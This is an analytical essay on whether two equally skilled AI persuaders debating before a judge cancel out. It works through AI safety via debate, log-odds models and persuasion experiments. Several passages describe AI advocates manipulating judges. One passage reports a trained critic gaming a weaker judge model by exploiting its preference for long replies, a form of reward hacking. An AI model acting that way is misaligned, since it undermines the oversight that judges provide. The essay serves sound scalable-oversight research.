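# Assumptions behind the claim that equally superhuman persuaders on opposite sides cancel out

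## Two opposing advocates, one judge, and the claim that their persuasion cancels

Courts, parliaments and debating societies settle questions by letting two parties argue opposite sides in front of someone who decides. AI researchers have studied a version in which both parties are AI systems and a person decides. One hope is that if the two sides argue equally well, their influence on the judge cancels out and the outcome depends only on the merits of the question. This matters most when the AI systems are superhuman persuaders, meaning they are better at changing minds than the best human persuaders, because the judge then has few other defences.

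Suppose a judge, such as a member of a parliamentary committee, hears two AI advocates argue opposite sides of whether a country should phase out animal farming. Each advocate earns a reward when the judge moves toward its side. Some of what they say bears on the question: how much farmed animals suffer, how to weigh a pig's suffering against a farmer's livelihood, and what would happen to diets and grassland without livestock. These reasons are the merits, and they stay the same whoever presents them and however well. The rest of an advocate's effect, the push, comes from skill, such as choosing which animal to describe first or adjusting its tone for a judge who grew up on a dairy farm. *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?* describes a working version of this set-up, with an AI judge, that covers 145 moral and opinion-based scenarios.

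A push need not be dishonest. Manipulation can produce one, but so can good writing, since well-written reasons can move a judge further than the same reasons in clumsy prose. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because a person or system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix the two.

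### One adviser, then two

Suppose that only the advocate for phasing out animal farming speaks. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and call the version with two opposed advocates debate. After a consultancy, the judge may have changed their mind without being able to tell how much of the change was due to the merits of the case. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could talk most people into something slightly crazy, such as believing that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, but not into believing that 1+1=3. Moral questions look more like the suspicion about the adviser than like the sum, because the judge has no quick way to check the answer.

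In one scenario that predates today's AI systems, a program takes any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and returns the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Nobody could then join a discussion without putting their own values at risk. Another early worry was that ordinary commercial training could improve persuasion on moral questions much faster than it improves moral judgement, without anyone having planned it. A developer can easily find out whether an argument persuaded people by asking them, but finding out whether it was correct takes an expert, and in philosophy even the experts have little agreement on what being correct would mean.

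*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems in text conversations shifted people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The shift in views shrank from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

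The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of the evidence on AI and elections, gives reasons to expect less persuasion outside the laboratory. A message has to win attention before it can persuade, and people resist messages that clash with their interests and values. The need to win attention matters little here because the judge has agreed to listen, but resistance still matters. A committee member who raises cattle, for example, may hardly change their mind, whoever is speaking.

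An equally strong opponent seems like a natural remedy, and it could help in two ways. It argues for the other side, and it brings up what the first advocate left out, such as the study that found the opposite or the farmers who have no other trade. The cancellation claim is only about the persuasive effect of the two sides' arguments. Someone could think debate is far better than consultancy because it supplies the missing information, and still doubt that these effects cancel.

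### Cancellation, a verdict on the merits, and victory for the true side

People tend to conflate three claims, the last of which is the strongest: that the two advocates' persuasion cancels, that the judge then decides on the merits, and that the true side wins.

In the strict sense, cancellation means that the two advocates' effects on the judge sum to zero, leaving the judge's starting view and the merits to determine the verdict. In a debate about eating meat, a judge who has eaten it every day for fifty years may start so far to one side that habit decides the case even if the advocates' effects cancel. To decide on the merits, the judge must also give the reasons their proper weight, and a balance between the advocates doesn't guarantee that.

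Victory for the true side requires two further assumptions. First, the merits that come out in the hearing have to favour the true answer, which they may not do if neither advocate knows the decisive consideration or neither gains by raising it. Second, there has to be a true answer. Nobody doubts that there is one about how many hens a country has, but some philosophers doubt that there is one about whether keeping them is wrong.

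The true side could also win without any cancellation, if being right gave an advocate an advantage that no amount of skill on the other side could offset. The best-known proposal for AI debate depends on a hope of this kind.

### The debate game of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one gains the other loses. The agents train by self-play, competing against copies of themselves, as the best chess and Go programs have done.

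"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument and rebuttal that two strong players chose to pursue, not all the arguments about Alaska and Bali.

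The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. The claim gives an advantage to the debater refuting a lie, and has little to do with opposing persuasion cancelling out.

In the mathematical model of Irving and colleagues, the judge H is a procedure that takes a question q, a statement x from Alice and a reply y from Bob, and returns 1 if Alice wins. In a debate of two statements, Alice has a winning strategy if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. Longer debates add further layers of "there is some" and "for every". Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play and enough rounds, a suitably chosen judge who can perform only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class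 of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A judge who hears only one agent can settle only problems in NP, a class that appears to be smaller and contains problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. Nothing in the model subtracts one debater's effect from the other's. Alice wins if she makes a statement that has no good answer, however skilled Bob is.

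They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two equally strong players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, so equal skill did not give the two sides equal chances. The rules also affected the size of the gap. The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

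Irving and colleagues want the agents to be about equally strong because an agent much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, not because they think equal persuasion cancels out. They also don't assign sides, so both agents may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood. The advocates in the animal farming case are assigned sides, as are the debaters in a later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. In that talk's setup, if the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, debater A gets a small reward and debater B a small penalty. Being able to present evidence should keep such debaters from making things up. Evidence can settle how a hen behaves in a cage of a given size, but it helps much less in deciding how much the hen's frustration matters.

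Irving and colleagues are unsure how well debate will work on moral questions. They grant that a reader could trust debate to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog but remain sceptical about complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument will move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also worry more generally about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A judge with a strong belief bias would not decide on the merits even if the two advocates' persuasion cancelled perfectly.

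### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The usual vocabulary for this contrast comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. His Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* sorts the means of winning a dispute by whom they help. A symmetric weapon, as he defined it in a later post, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, works just as well for the bad guys as for the good guys. Violence is the obvious example, but rhetoric is also symmetric, since Martin Luther King and Hitler could both move a crowd. So are documentaries. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer was caused by asbestos and cured through research the company funded. Alexander thinks logical argument is different because, in good conditions, it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right.

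For opposing AI advocates to help a judge, rhetoric has to be a symmetric weapon, one that helps both sides equally, so that it cancels. Truth has to be asymmetric and favour the side that is right, or it will cancel too and leave the judge where they started. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* credits Davis Kingsley with the further point that a weapon can be asymmetric in favour of the bad side. For example, if falsehoods about farming were easier to make vivid than truths, the persuasion of two equally skilled advocates would not fully cancel, and the residual would push the judge towards the falsehoods.

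Symmetry in Alexander's sense is also weaker than cancellation. He expects the effects of rival documentaries to average out over time. On some days the health institute tells the better story and people smoke less, on others the tobacco company does and they smoke more, and overall smoking stays the same. But luck still decides each contest. Cancellation requires the net effect to be zero in a single hearing before a single judge. An average over many decisions doesn't help a country that decides only once whether to phase out animal farming.

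Experiments give some support to the idea that AI rhetoric is symmetric, meaning that it is as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two language models steered people towards right or wrong answers. Compared with a control group, steering towards right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points, and steering towards wrong ones lowered it by 15.1 and 17.5 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots talking politics with potential voters were equally persuasive when truthful and when lying. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute review cites a chatbot that was very effective at reducing belief in false conspiracy theories but did not reduce belief in true ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. All of these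 experiments had a single, unopposed persuader, so they are evidence about whether falsehood is a handicap for an AI persuader, but not about what happens when two of them address the same person.

For moral questions, the two kinds of weapon are hard to tell apart. Slaughterhouse footage is rhetoric if the advocate chose it for its shock, but it also shows what happens to the animals, and a judge who had never seen it might reasonably think they had learned something relevant to the merits. Alexander makes the same point starting from emotion, when he treats the anger of someone whose brother was killed by a fascist as a placeholder for a serious argument against fascism.

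### A reconstruction and its four assumptions

Several writers discuss ideas close to the cancellation claim, but none of them defends the whole argument from equal skill to a verdict on the merits. The full argument is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to rely on cancellation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the possibility that content which language models produce for both sides of an issue would simply cancel out. The Knight First Amendment Institute review notes that political actors have usually adapted to innovations that others established. This is a reason to expect rivals to catch up, but it implies nothing about how equally matched rivals affect a judge. Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to rejecting the claim. They note that even with equal access, the companies that build the systems could tilt a contest by deciding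 which positions their models will argue for.

That person would have to accept four assumptions:

- Equal capability: the two advocates are equally good at persuading this judge on this question, whichever side each of them has.
- Additivity: each argument moves the judge by the same amount whatever else the judge has heard, so that opposite effects subtract cleanly.
- Zero-sum incentives: whatever one advocate gains the other loses, so the two have no shared interest in misleading the judge or in keeping quiet about something.
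- A summing judge: the judge reaches a verdict by adding up the pushes and the merits, and does nothing else with them, such as distrusting both advocates or refusing to decide.

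## The cancellation argument written out step by step

Cancellation means that opposing changes in belief add up to zero, so the argument needs a scale on which those changes can be added. Probabilities work poorly because they cannot exceed 100%. An argument that moves a judge from 50% to 73% cannot raise a judge already at 90% by the same 23 points. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), have no ceiling. On this scale an even chance is 0, 73% is about +1, 27% is about −1 and 95% is about +3.

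Let Advocate A argue for phasing out animal farming and Advocate B against, and count movement towards a phase-out as positive. The argument then rests on one equation:

final view = starting view + merits + push A − push B

If the two pushes are equal they drop out, and the judge ends at the starting view plus the merits.

Equations of this form already exist in AI theory and in economics. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) derives one for a judge who follows Bayes' rule and hears statistically independent pieces of evidence. Each piece shifts the judge's log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A finding twice as probable if the claim is true adds log 2, or about 0.7. If each debater has N turns and uses them on its strongest evidence,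 the judge ends at the prior plus the N strongest pieces for the claim, minus the N strongest against it. There is no term for push, because this judge gives every piece its exact weight. The judge can still reach the wrong conclusion if the debate stops early. Suppose the case against a phase-out is one large consideration, and the case for it is forty small ones that together outweigh it. After five turns each, the judge will favour the case against.

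The push comes in with Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, who modelled a trial. A plaintiff and a defendant spend resources on producing evidence, and the court updates its belief in guilt on what it sees, without asking what lay behind it. In logarithms, the simplest version of their model becomes:

log-odds of guilt = prior log-odds + log(φ/(1−φ)) + log f(R₁) − log f(R₂)

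Here R₁ and R₂ are what the plaintiff and the defendant spend, and f converts spending into strength of evidence. The number φ is above one half if the defendant is guilty and below it if not, because the truth makes evidence easier to produce. The terms correspond only loosely to the starting view, the merits and the two pushes, because money spent on a trial also uncovers genuine evidence.

Nobody can measure a ratio like Kovařík and Carey's for a moral question. A figure for the merits represents how far the reasons ought to move a judge who weighed them properly, and the figures in the examples below are stipulated.

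### What each assumption contributes

Writing the equation down already takes two of the four assumptions, additivity and a summing judge. Additivity lets each push appear as a fixed quantity. Suppose instead that A's slaughterhouse footage makes B's figures on farm incomes sound callous. The effect of B's figures then depends on whether the judge has seen the footage, and the equation needs another term:

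final view = starting view + merits + push A − push B + interaction

Equal pushes are no longer enough for the persuaders to cancel out, because the interaction remains after the pushes offset each other. Experiments are needed to find out how often real judges respond this way and whether log-odds are the right scale for them.

The summing judge is what makes the right-hand side the judge's actual view. Imagine a committee member who distrusts all advocates and takes in only a fifth of what either of them offers:

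final view = starting view + 0.2 × (merits + push A − push B)

Equal pushes still cancel for this distrustful judge, but distrust weakens the effect of the merits as well as the effect of persuasion. Merits worth +0.5 would move an undecided judge to 62% at full weight, but they move this judge only to 52%.

Zero-sum incentives supply the minus sign. If the advocates share an interest, part of each push points the same way, and that part adds up when it ought to subtract:

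final view = starting view + merits + push A − push B + shared push

Equal capability does the last piece of work by setting push A equal to push B. Without it the judge is left with a residual, the difference between the two pushes:

final view = starting view + merits + residual

After a perfect cancellation, a judge who begins at −1, or 27%, and hears merits worth +0.5 still ends at −0.5, or 38%.

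### How the residual grows with the strength of the advocates

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. The judge starts undecided, at 0. The merits favour a phase-out and are worth +0.5, so the judge should end at 62%. B, on the wrong side, has a push 5% larger than A's. If A's push is 1 and B's is 1.05, the residual is −0.05 and the judge ends at 0.45, or 61%, which hardly matters. If A's push is 20 and B's is 21, the residual is −1 and the judge ends at −0.5, or 38%, so the verdict flips even though B's push is still only 5% larger.

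This happens because the residual is a percentage of the push, which grows, while the merits stay the same. The verdict holds only while the edge multiplied by the size of the push is less than the merits. The largest edge the judge can tolerate is therefore the merits divided by the size of the push, so stronger advocates have to be more evenly matched. The limit is 50% for pushes of size 1 and 2.5% for pushes of size 20.

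Unopposed, a push of 20 would take an undecided judge to odds of nearly 500 million to one. By comparison, the 12.9-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured right after a conversation would be a push of about 0.5, if points on their scale could be treated as probabilities. Much smaller pushes than 20 can still be dangerous, because the merits may be small. On a closely balanced question, with merits worth 0.1, a 5% edge for the side with the weaker case produces a tie once the pushes reach size 2. Many of the moral questions that people would want to put before two advocates are presumably close.

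A fair objection is that a stronger advocate also brings out more of the merits, so both sides of the comparison grow. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied a similar question in legal disputes. They reasoned that one AI advocate could beat another either by finding a point the other had missed or by making the same point more convincingly, so they had the advocates write arguments both with and without a summary of what the lawyers in the real case had argued. If the stronger advocates won by finding better points, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up. For most of the AI judges, the stronger advocates' advantage was about the same either way, which suggests that a good part of it lay in presentation. The supply of good reasons on a question is also finite, so an advocate that has found them all can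 improve only by presenting them better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a residual grew with training. One network was trained to play both advocates before a weaker judge model that never changed. One advocate solved mathematics problems and the other, the critic, attacked the solutions. Each advocate lost whatever share of the judge's votes the other won. In early runs the critic's replies grew steadily longer, and it came to win on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

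### Chance variation from one debate to the next

Now suppose that neither side has an edge on average, but the size of each push varies. A's opening example might suit the judge on one day and not on another, and language models usually produce different words each time they run. Suppose each push varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of its average size. The residual then has a standard deviation of about 14% of that size (10% times the square root of two), and the verdict goes against the merits whenever the residual falls below −0.5. For pushes of size 1, that threshold is more than three and a half standard deviations below zero, so the verdict goes against the merits about 0.02% of the time. For pushes of size 20, it is less than a fifth of a standard deviation below zero, and the rate rises to about 43%.

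| Average size of each push | Final view if the wrong side has a 5% edge | Edge at which the judge is tied | Verdicts against the merits with no edge but 10% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 36% |
| 20 | 38% | 2.5% | 43% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 49% |

In the last column, the advocates are equal on average in every row, but the verdict gets closer to a coin toss as they get stronger. As with Alexander's rival documentaries, being equal on average doesn't mean that they cancel out in each case.

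The 43% error rate at size 20 assumes that the two pushes vary independently. If the judge is tired and takes in less from both sides, both pushes fall together and the difference between them barely changes. With a correlation of 0.9 between the pushes, the error rate drops to about 29%.

The advocate with the weaker case may also want the variation. In the illustration, that side almost always loses when pushes are small and steady, but wins more than 40% of the time when they are large and erratic. Kovařík and Carey note that a losing Go player sometimes deliberately complicates the game to make the outcome less certain, and they expect the same in AI debates. An advocate for the wrong side can do this without lying, by opening several difficult side issues at once.

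Tests that look only at averages can miss all of this. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 AI judges (some of them the same model with different settings) 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. In each trial they drew one argument for each party at random, always from different AI advocates, so that in the long run no advocate had the better side more often than another. If an advocate wins more than half its trials, its arguments must then explain the extra wins. They measure a judge's persuadability by how far the advocates' win rates depart from 50%. Every judge was persuadable to some degree, and the stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time. Suttle and Lillis also point out that a win rate of 50% would be ambiguous, because a judge who reasons independently and one who decides at random would both produce it. The two equal advocates of size 20 in the table would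 each win half their cases under this design, even though 43% of the verdicts went against the merits.

### Whether the edge lies in the effort or in the effect

The illustration assumes that one side's push is 5% stronger, but the 5% edge could instead be in the effort behind the push, such as computing power or the number of drafts an advocate tries before it speaks. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two kinds of models of lawsuits, election campaigns and other contests. In one kind, success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, and in the other it depends on the difference. If the judge's log-odds depend on the difference, the effect of a 5% edge in effort grows with the scale of the contest, as in the table, but if they depend on the ratio, the effect need not grow.

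The equation from Skaperdas and Vaidya shows why. Let f(R) be R raised to some power m. Each push is then m × log R, and the residual is m times the logarithm of the ratio of the two efforts. A 5% edge leaves a residual of about 0.05 × m, whether the parties spend thousands or billions. With m equal to 1, the judge in the illustration ends at 61% at every scale. The ratio form also has good theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya reviewed the functions that economists use for contests, sorted their derivations into four types, and reported that all four can produce the ratio form.

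This objection to the growing residual holds, but only if advocates get stronger by putting in more effort, with each unit of effort having the same effect as before. Superhuman persuasion could just as well mean that the same effort has more effect, which is a rise in m. At m = 20, the 5% edge in effort amounts to nearly 1, and the judge is back at 38%.

Persuasive skill threatens the verdict when it grows relative to the merits. A judge who became more sensitive to everything would not face this danger, because that sensitivity multiplies the truth term along with both sides' efforts. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow for such a sensitivity, modeled on experiments in which perceived brightness and loudness follow a power of the physical stimulus. At a sensitivity of twenty, merits of 0.5 and a residual of −0.05 would become 10 and −1, and the right side would win by more than before.

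### The reply that persuasion saturates

The best defence of the cancellation argument is that the arithmetic is right but pushes never get so large. Once an advocate has found the most telling example, the clearest wording and the tone that suits this judge, further skill may add almost nothing. If no push can exceed 2, a 5% edge amounts to at most 0.1, and the judge in the illustration ends no lower than 60%. Superhuman advocates might even cancel better than mediocre ones, because two advocates near the same upper limit have nearly equal effects, however much they differ in skill.

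Skaperdas and Vaidya have a second model with this property. In it each party either finds a convincing piece of evidence or finds nothing, and spending only raises the probability of finding it. In a symmetrical special case the plaintiff wins with probability

1/2 + (α/2) × (h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's probabilities of finding evidence, and α is a constant below 1. Probabilities stop at 1, so the effect of spending stops too. When both sides spend enough to be almost certain of finding something, the difference vanishes. But in this model the truth can affect the outcome only by making evidence easier to find for the side that is right. If both sides are sure to find theirs, that advantage has gone as well, and the plaintiff wins half the time whether or not the defendant is guilty. Saturation of this kind delivers balance without a verdict on the merits.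 For the reply to succeed, pushes have to level off while the judge goes on responding to reasons.

Experiments with a single advocate give mixed support for the idea that persuasiveness levels off as models grow. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) had language models try to persuade other language models. Enlarging the persuader from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters brought marginal gains and sometimes slight losses, and the size of the listener mattered far more, but these were small models from one family. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 17 models whose training computation varied ten-thousandfold. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion, with no sign of levelling off. The study also suggests that further training after the initial stage may add more than scale does.

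Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* gives a different reason to expect a limit. If AI persuades mainly by producing facts, then what people can come to believe ultimately depends on what anyone can reasonably claim about the world. That limit is looser for moral questions, which facts alone do not settle.

The harder problem for the reply is that the ceiling may differ between the two sides. Suppose that no advocate can get more than 2.2 out of the case for a phase-out, while the case against can yield 3, perhaps because most judges eat meat and welcome reasons to continue. Two perfect advocates then leave a residual of −0.8, which no further improvement in either can remove. This outweighs merits of 0.5 and puts the judge at 43%.

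People can also impose a ceiling on persuasion. Kenton and colleagues limited their critic's replies to 150 words, which stopped it from dominating. With limits in place, the judge model stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on, whereas it got steadily worse when it heard only the solver. The solver's best accuracy was also about two percentage points higher with a critic than without. But the limit kept the critic from making some points as fully or as clearly as the judge might have needed. A word limit restricts the substance of an argument as well as its persuasive force, and a moral argument may need more words than an objection to a line of algebra.

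### Weaker conditions that would also be enough

If the starting view is neutral, a good verdict requires only that any leftover push toward the wrong side be weaker than the merits, not that the pushes cancel exactly. In the illustration, this leaves room for error when the pushes are small, and on lopsided questions it leaves a good deal of room even when the pushes are large.

The argument doesn't need additivity either. It is enough that swapping the two pushes reverses their net effect without changing its size. Equal pushes then have a net effect of zero, whatever the shape of the response. Suppose a judge discounts forceful advocacy, so that the net response is the difference between the pushes divided by one plus their sum. This response is far from additive, because each advocate's effect depends on how forceful the other is. Equal pushes still cancel, and pushes of 20 and 21 leave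 a residual of only −0.02, so the judge ends at 62%.

Kovařík and Carey obtain a similar symmetry from the rules of the debate. If the order of speaking is random, the judge treats both debaters alike, and both play as well as possible, then swapping their answers exactly reverses their expected rewards. Their proof does not use additivity. It rules out an advantage for either debater, but one answer may still have an advantage over the other, either on its merits or because it is easier to make persuasive.

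Averaging over debates with sides swapped likewise cancels differences in the advocates' skill, but not an advantage that belongs to one side of the question. Suppose B is the stronger advocate, with a push of 21 against 20, and the debate is held twice before fresh judges, with the advocates switching sides. The first judge ends at log-odds of −0.5, or 38%, and the second at +1.5, or 82%. The average log-odds is +0.5, which equals the contribution of the merits, and reaching it required neither more skill nor a better judge. But if the case against a phase-out is easier to argue, regardless of who argues it, the extra push favors that side in both debates and remains in the average.

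Repeating a debate also reduces the effect of chance variation, but stronger advocates make more repetitions necessary. With pushes of size 20 that vary by 10%, reducing the risk of a wrong verdict to 5% takes about 87 independent debates on the same question. The number rises with the square of the push, so pushes of size 100 would require more than 2,000. That may be feasible for AI advocates before AI judges, but a parliamentary committee will not hold 87 hearings on animal farming.

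Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the same model for both advocates, on questions about little-known science and technology, and showed every debate in both orders. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and the accuracy of a human panel with weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges showed no significant improvement under any of the voting or discussion rules, even when the panels grew from three judges to seven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests one reason why adding judges may not help. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats that it reviewed, at least 70% of the AI judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right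 one. In one set of 120 debates, every error was of that kind.

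## Equal capability and unequal positions

The easiest way to get two equally capable advocates is to run the same model twice, as Irving and colleagues proposed and many experiments since have done. But the cancellation argument also requires both advocates to have the same effect on the particular judge and question, whichever side each argues, and two copies of one model can easily differ in their effect.

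### What could be equal

Copies of one model know the same facts and write equally well, but rival models of the same generation may not. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test by the think tank ISD, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 84% accurate on questions about US elections and Grok 4.3 was 66% accurate. Further training can also create a gap between two models that started out the same. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that models tuned for persuasion were up to 50% more effective than untuned ones. A gap in computing power seems to matter less, since doubling the training computation adds only about half a percentage point of persuasion, on the figures in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

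One advocate might know more about the judge, for example that a committee member grew up on a dairy farm. So far this looks like a small advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages a language model tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A superhuman advocate might make better use of the same knowledge.

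The judge may also trust one advocate less than the other. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with the same ChatGPT model, which was given the same instructions each time. Some had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the opposing party, and the model persuaded them less. A committee member who learns that a meat company pays for one advocate and an animal charity for the other may likewise trust one of them less, even if both are the same program.

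Copies of a model can also differ in how much they say, whether they are willing to mislead, and how much persuasive material their side of the question offers. These differences matter more, and the last one remains whichever model is used.

### Assigned sides and chess with a missing piece

Let v be the probability that the case for phasing out animal farming wins before this judge when both advocates argue as well as they can. If two equal advocates toss a coin for sides, each of them wins with probability

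½ × v + ½ × (1 − v) = ½

whatever v is. Before the toss their prospects are equal. After it, the advocate for a phase-out wins with probability v, which could be 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01. Game theorists call a game symmetric when the payoffs depend only on the strategies in play and not on who plays them. A game in which either player may take either side can be symmetric in this sense, but the symmetry need not survive once somebody assigns the sides.

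Chess shows how much the starting position can matter between equally strong players. From the normal starting position, games between top programs of similar strength nearly always end in a draw. Stockfish, one of the strongest, scores positions so that 0.0 means an almost certain draw against an equal opponent, while 1.0, an advantage of about one pawn, means a 50% chance of winning. A side that is one pawn down can often still draw, but a side that is two down usually loses, according to *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), an article from LCZero, another chess program's project. A knight is worth about three pawns, so if White starts without one, White should lose almost every game, even when the same program plays both sides.

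Better play also makes the starting position matter more. The chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated in 2008 that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around international master level. For average eight-year-olds, he estimated that a knight makes up for perhaps 50 points, because weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one knight hardly matters.

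Arguments may work in a similar way. Suppose each push is the advocate's skill, s, multiplied by the persuasive material on its side, a for a phase-out and b against it. Then

residual = (s × a) − (s × b) = s × (a − b)

Even when the advocates are equally skilled, the part of their influence that doesn't cancel out grows with their skill. A 5% advantage in the material they have to work with can flip the verdict, just as a 5% advantage in ability can.

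How bad a positional advantage is depends on its source. Better reasons give a side an advantage, and people who favour AI debate want strong advocates to bring that out. The advantage is a problem when it comes from material that sways the judge more than its relevance warrants. Opponents of a phase-out can appeal to memories of family meals, and supporters can show footage from a slaughterhouse. Both have some relevance, but there is no reason to expect their effect on a particular judge to be proportional to it.

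Some board games make an uneven start fair by having one player make the opening move and the other choose which side to play. A committee could do the same by letting Advocate A word the proposal, with a phase-out over 10, 20 or 40 years, and then letting Advocate B pick a side. Since B would pick the side more likely to win, A would look for the wording that gave both sides an equal chance. This would be fair to the advocates but useless to the committee, because the chance of winning depends on the merits and the judge's starting view as well as on persuasive material. A would balance all three together, so the verdict would be close to a coin toss even if the reasons clearly favoured one side.

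The positional advantage is also hard to measure on a moral question. Researchers might hold many debates in which the persuaders swap sides and find that the case for a phase-out wins 70% of the time, but either better reasons or more moving material would produce that figure. They have no known answer to check the win rate against, which they would have on a factual question.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

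The most detailed evidence on why one persuader outdoes another comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten stances on British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

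In the first experiment, AI beat 132 ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

In the second experiment, 43 of these debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A training tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

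The researchers also tested the AI with its replies limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI beat them by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

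These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI still had a small effect, but the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A committee that votes on the day of the hearing would vote before either side's effect had faded. Waiting a few months would shrink any net effect, but the judge might also forget the merits.

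### Equal volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. People had almost no sense of which persuaders were making false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with the feeling that the other party had lied.

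It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or the length of the list might look like a sign of a strong case. The difference matters for the cancellation argument because someone impressed by a list's length is responding only to push, while someone who finds a reason they care about is responding at least partly to the merits. The evidence on claims is also mainly correlational, because the limits on the AI changed its speed and the length of its messages along with the number of claims.

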